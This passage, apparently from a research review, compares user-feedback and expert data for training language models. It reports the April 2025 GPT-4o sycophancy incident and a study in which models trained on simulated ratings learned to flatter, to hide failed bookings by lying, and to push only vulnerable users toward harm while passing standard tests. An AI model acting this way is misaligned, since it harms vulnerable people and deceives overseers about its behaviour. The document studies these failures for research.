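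This matters for user data because thumbs-up ratings and expressions of satisfaction are judgements of single answers. An answer that pleased someone in 2023 might have disappointed the same person a year later, so a developer who pools such ratings from several years mixes different standards. Comparisons between two answers should be less affected. Chen and colleagues show that a developer can correct most of the drift by tracking how judgements of other unchanged models change over the same period. The correction reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

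### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned how user approval can mislead when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

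OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including ones to memory and the freshness of the data, which had each looked beneficial on their own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

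A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the reward from ratings scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the main reward has weight $1-w$, the frank answer leads by

$$(1-w)-2w=1-3w.$$

Training favours flattery only when the ratings make up more than a third of the total. OpenAI has not published the weight it actually gave the ratings, or any test that removed one change at a time, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

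OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those it required before a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

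The user trial could not have provided an independent check, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn them. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. OpenAI's only warning came from the testers, who judged the model by other criteria.

OpenAI then made sycophancy tests part of its release process and said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even when user trials went well. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle changes. It also said it would revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop training on ratings.

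### When a few users reward harmful answers

The flattery in GPT-4o was widespread enough for OpenAI to notice within days. A model that misbehaves with only a few people would be harder to catch. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this possibility with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already had safety training, and applied KTO repeatedly, each time on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the latest version's answers. The original Llama model simulated the users' ratings, except in the setting where users asked for advice, where GPT-4o-mini did.

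| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful that the user wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | A user who does it and enjoys it at first | To leave out the risks |
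| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In these runs, every user rewarded the bad behaviour. The team then made the therapy setting more realistic by letting most users reward good advice. The model could read a short background on each user, with hints that vulnerable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the rest appropriate advice. This targeting did not depend on the exact wording of the backgrounds, and it appeared even when nobody was described as gullible.

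By encouraging only the vulnerable 2 per cent of users, the model gets good ratings from both groups. Encouraging everyone would annoy the other 98 per cent, and encouraging nobody would disappoint the vulnerable users. Targeting also makes the problem harder to detect. Someone who reads 50 conversations chosen at random has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no vulnerable user, and this model did not differ from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

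The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Mixing in safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training set, although it improved scores on the standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to steer users away from booking instead.

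None of this involved real users, and the team concedes that the advice setting was especially unrealistic. Simulated users may also be easier to learn from than real ones because, as Li and colleagues found, they give usable feedback far more often. With noisier ratings, a model might need far more conversations to find a group as small as 2 per cent of users, though a popular chatbot has plenty of conversations.

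The evidence from real people is less extreme. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead human annotators about factual and coding questions. The GPT-4o update shows that ratings from real users may push a deployed model towards flattery, but OpenAI did not report that the model singled out vulnerable people. It said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. Memory gives a model the kind of background information that the simulated therapist used to single out vulnerable users.

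Paid annotators offer some protection because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. That protection disappears when the annotators themselves hold long conversations with the model.

### The case against experts

Experts have blind spots, and a developer chooses which experts to hire. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's contractors partly because their judgements agreed with those of its researchers. Such a group can apply a standard consistently without representing the people who will use the model. Larger projects, such as NVIDIA's, recruit from more countries, but requiring degrees or professional experience still excludes most of the public.

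Experts also judge by their employer's rules. OpenAI describes the testers who doubted the GPT-4o update as model designers who had "internalized the Model Spec", its document on how its models should behave. This probably helped them notice the problem, since the document discourages sycophancy. But it also means their approval shows whether a model behaves as OpenAI wants, which may not be what a particular user wants. Rubrics have the same effect in more detail, because the developer or its vendor chose what each criterion rewards.

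Experts may also disagree where a question has no single right answer. Lin and colleagues argue that these disagreements often reflect professional diversity rather than careless work, and that even one expert's judgement can change over time. Before it was trained on any expert's scores, their model matched one expert's exactly 34 per cent of the time and another's only 2 per cent. The choice of expert would therefore decide how much the model had to change, and in which direction.

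Knowing an answer's source can sway experts too. In Shekar and colleagues' study, experts rated AI-written medical answers significantly higher when they did not know the source. Developers can prevent this by hiding the source, as most comparison projects do.

Another problem is that experts' prompts differ from those of real users. An expert who invents a task tends to include the details needed to answer it, whereas users leave things out, change their minds and ask about subjects that no vendor thought to cover. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in an SFT mixture from 0 to 30 and then 70 per cent. The resulting models won more often on ArenaHard, a test whose results closely track Arena votes. Data from users thus helped the models to please such users, though part of the gain may come from training on prompts like those in the test.

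Users may also know more than annotators. Cai and Li argue that as people use models for more varied work, prompts will increasingly cover topics that hired annotators don't know but users often do. An engineer who asks about her own company's software can judge the answer better than a general programmer can. The patient who asked about lung surgery was in the opposite position. So whether the user or the expert is more likely to judge correctly depends on the kind of request.

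### A trial at equal cost

Developers have to decide how to divide a budget between experts and user logs, but there seems to be no published trial that spends the same amount on each and compares the results. The roughly 150,000 dollars that 1,000 expert demonstrations might cost could instead pay for filtering a large log and generating many more answers with a model. A useful trial would take all its prompts from one log, whose users had agreed to this, and fine-tune copies of the same base model on four sets of demonstrations:

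1. Experts write the answers.
2. A strong model writes the answers without seeing how users reacted to the originals.
3. The same model writes the answers with the users' reactions in view, and a filter removes poor ones.
4. Half the budget goes to the first method and half to the third.

The second set is needed because a gain from log data may come entirely from the prompts, as it did in some of Liu and colleagues' tests. Each model would then go through the same RLHF stage. The people who sent the test prompts would compare the final answers without knowing which model wrote them, and specialists would compare the same answers after checking the facts. The researchers should report the two groups' verdicts separately, since the groups could prefer different models. For some requests, they could also ask later whether the code ran or the advice worked.

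The judging would cost little compared with the demonstrations. About 780 comparisons give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 55 to 45 preference between two models. At the Arena experts' pace, these would take 40 to 65 hours and cost roughly 6,000 to 10,000 dollars at 150 dollars an hour. Specialists would need longer for difficult questions, and detecting rare but serious harms would require far more comparisons, or a test set chosen to provoke them.
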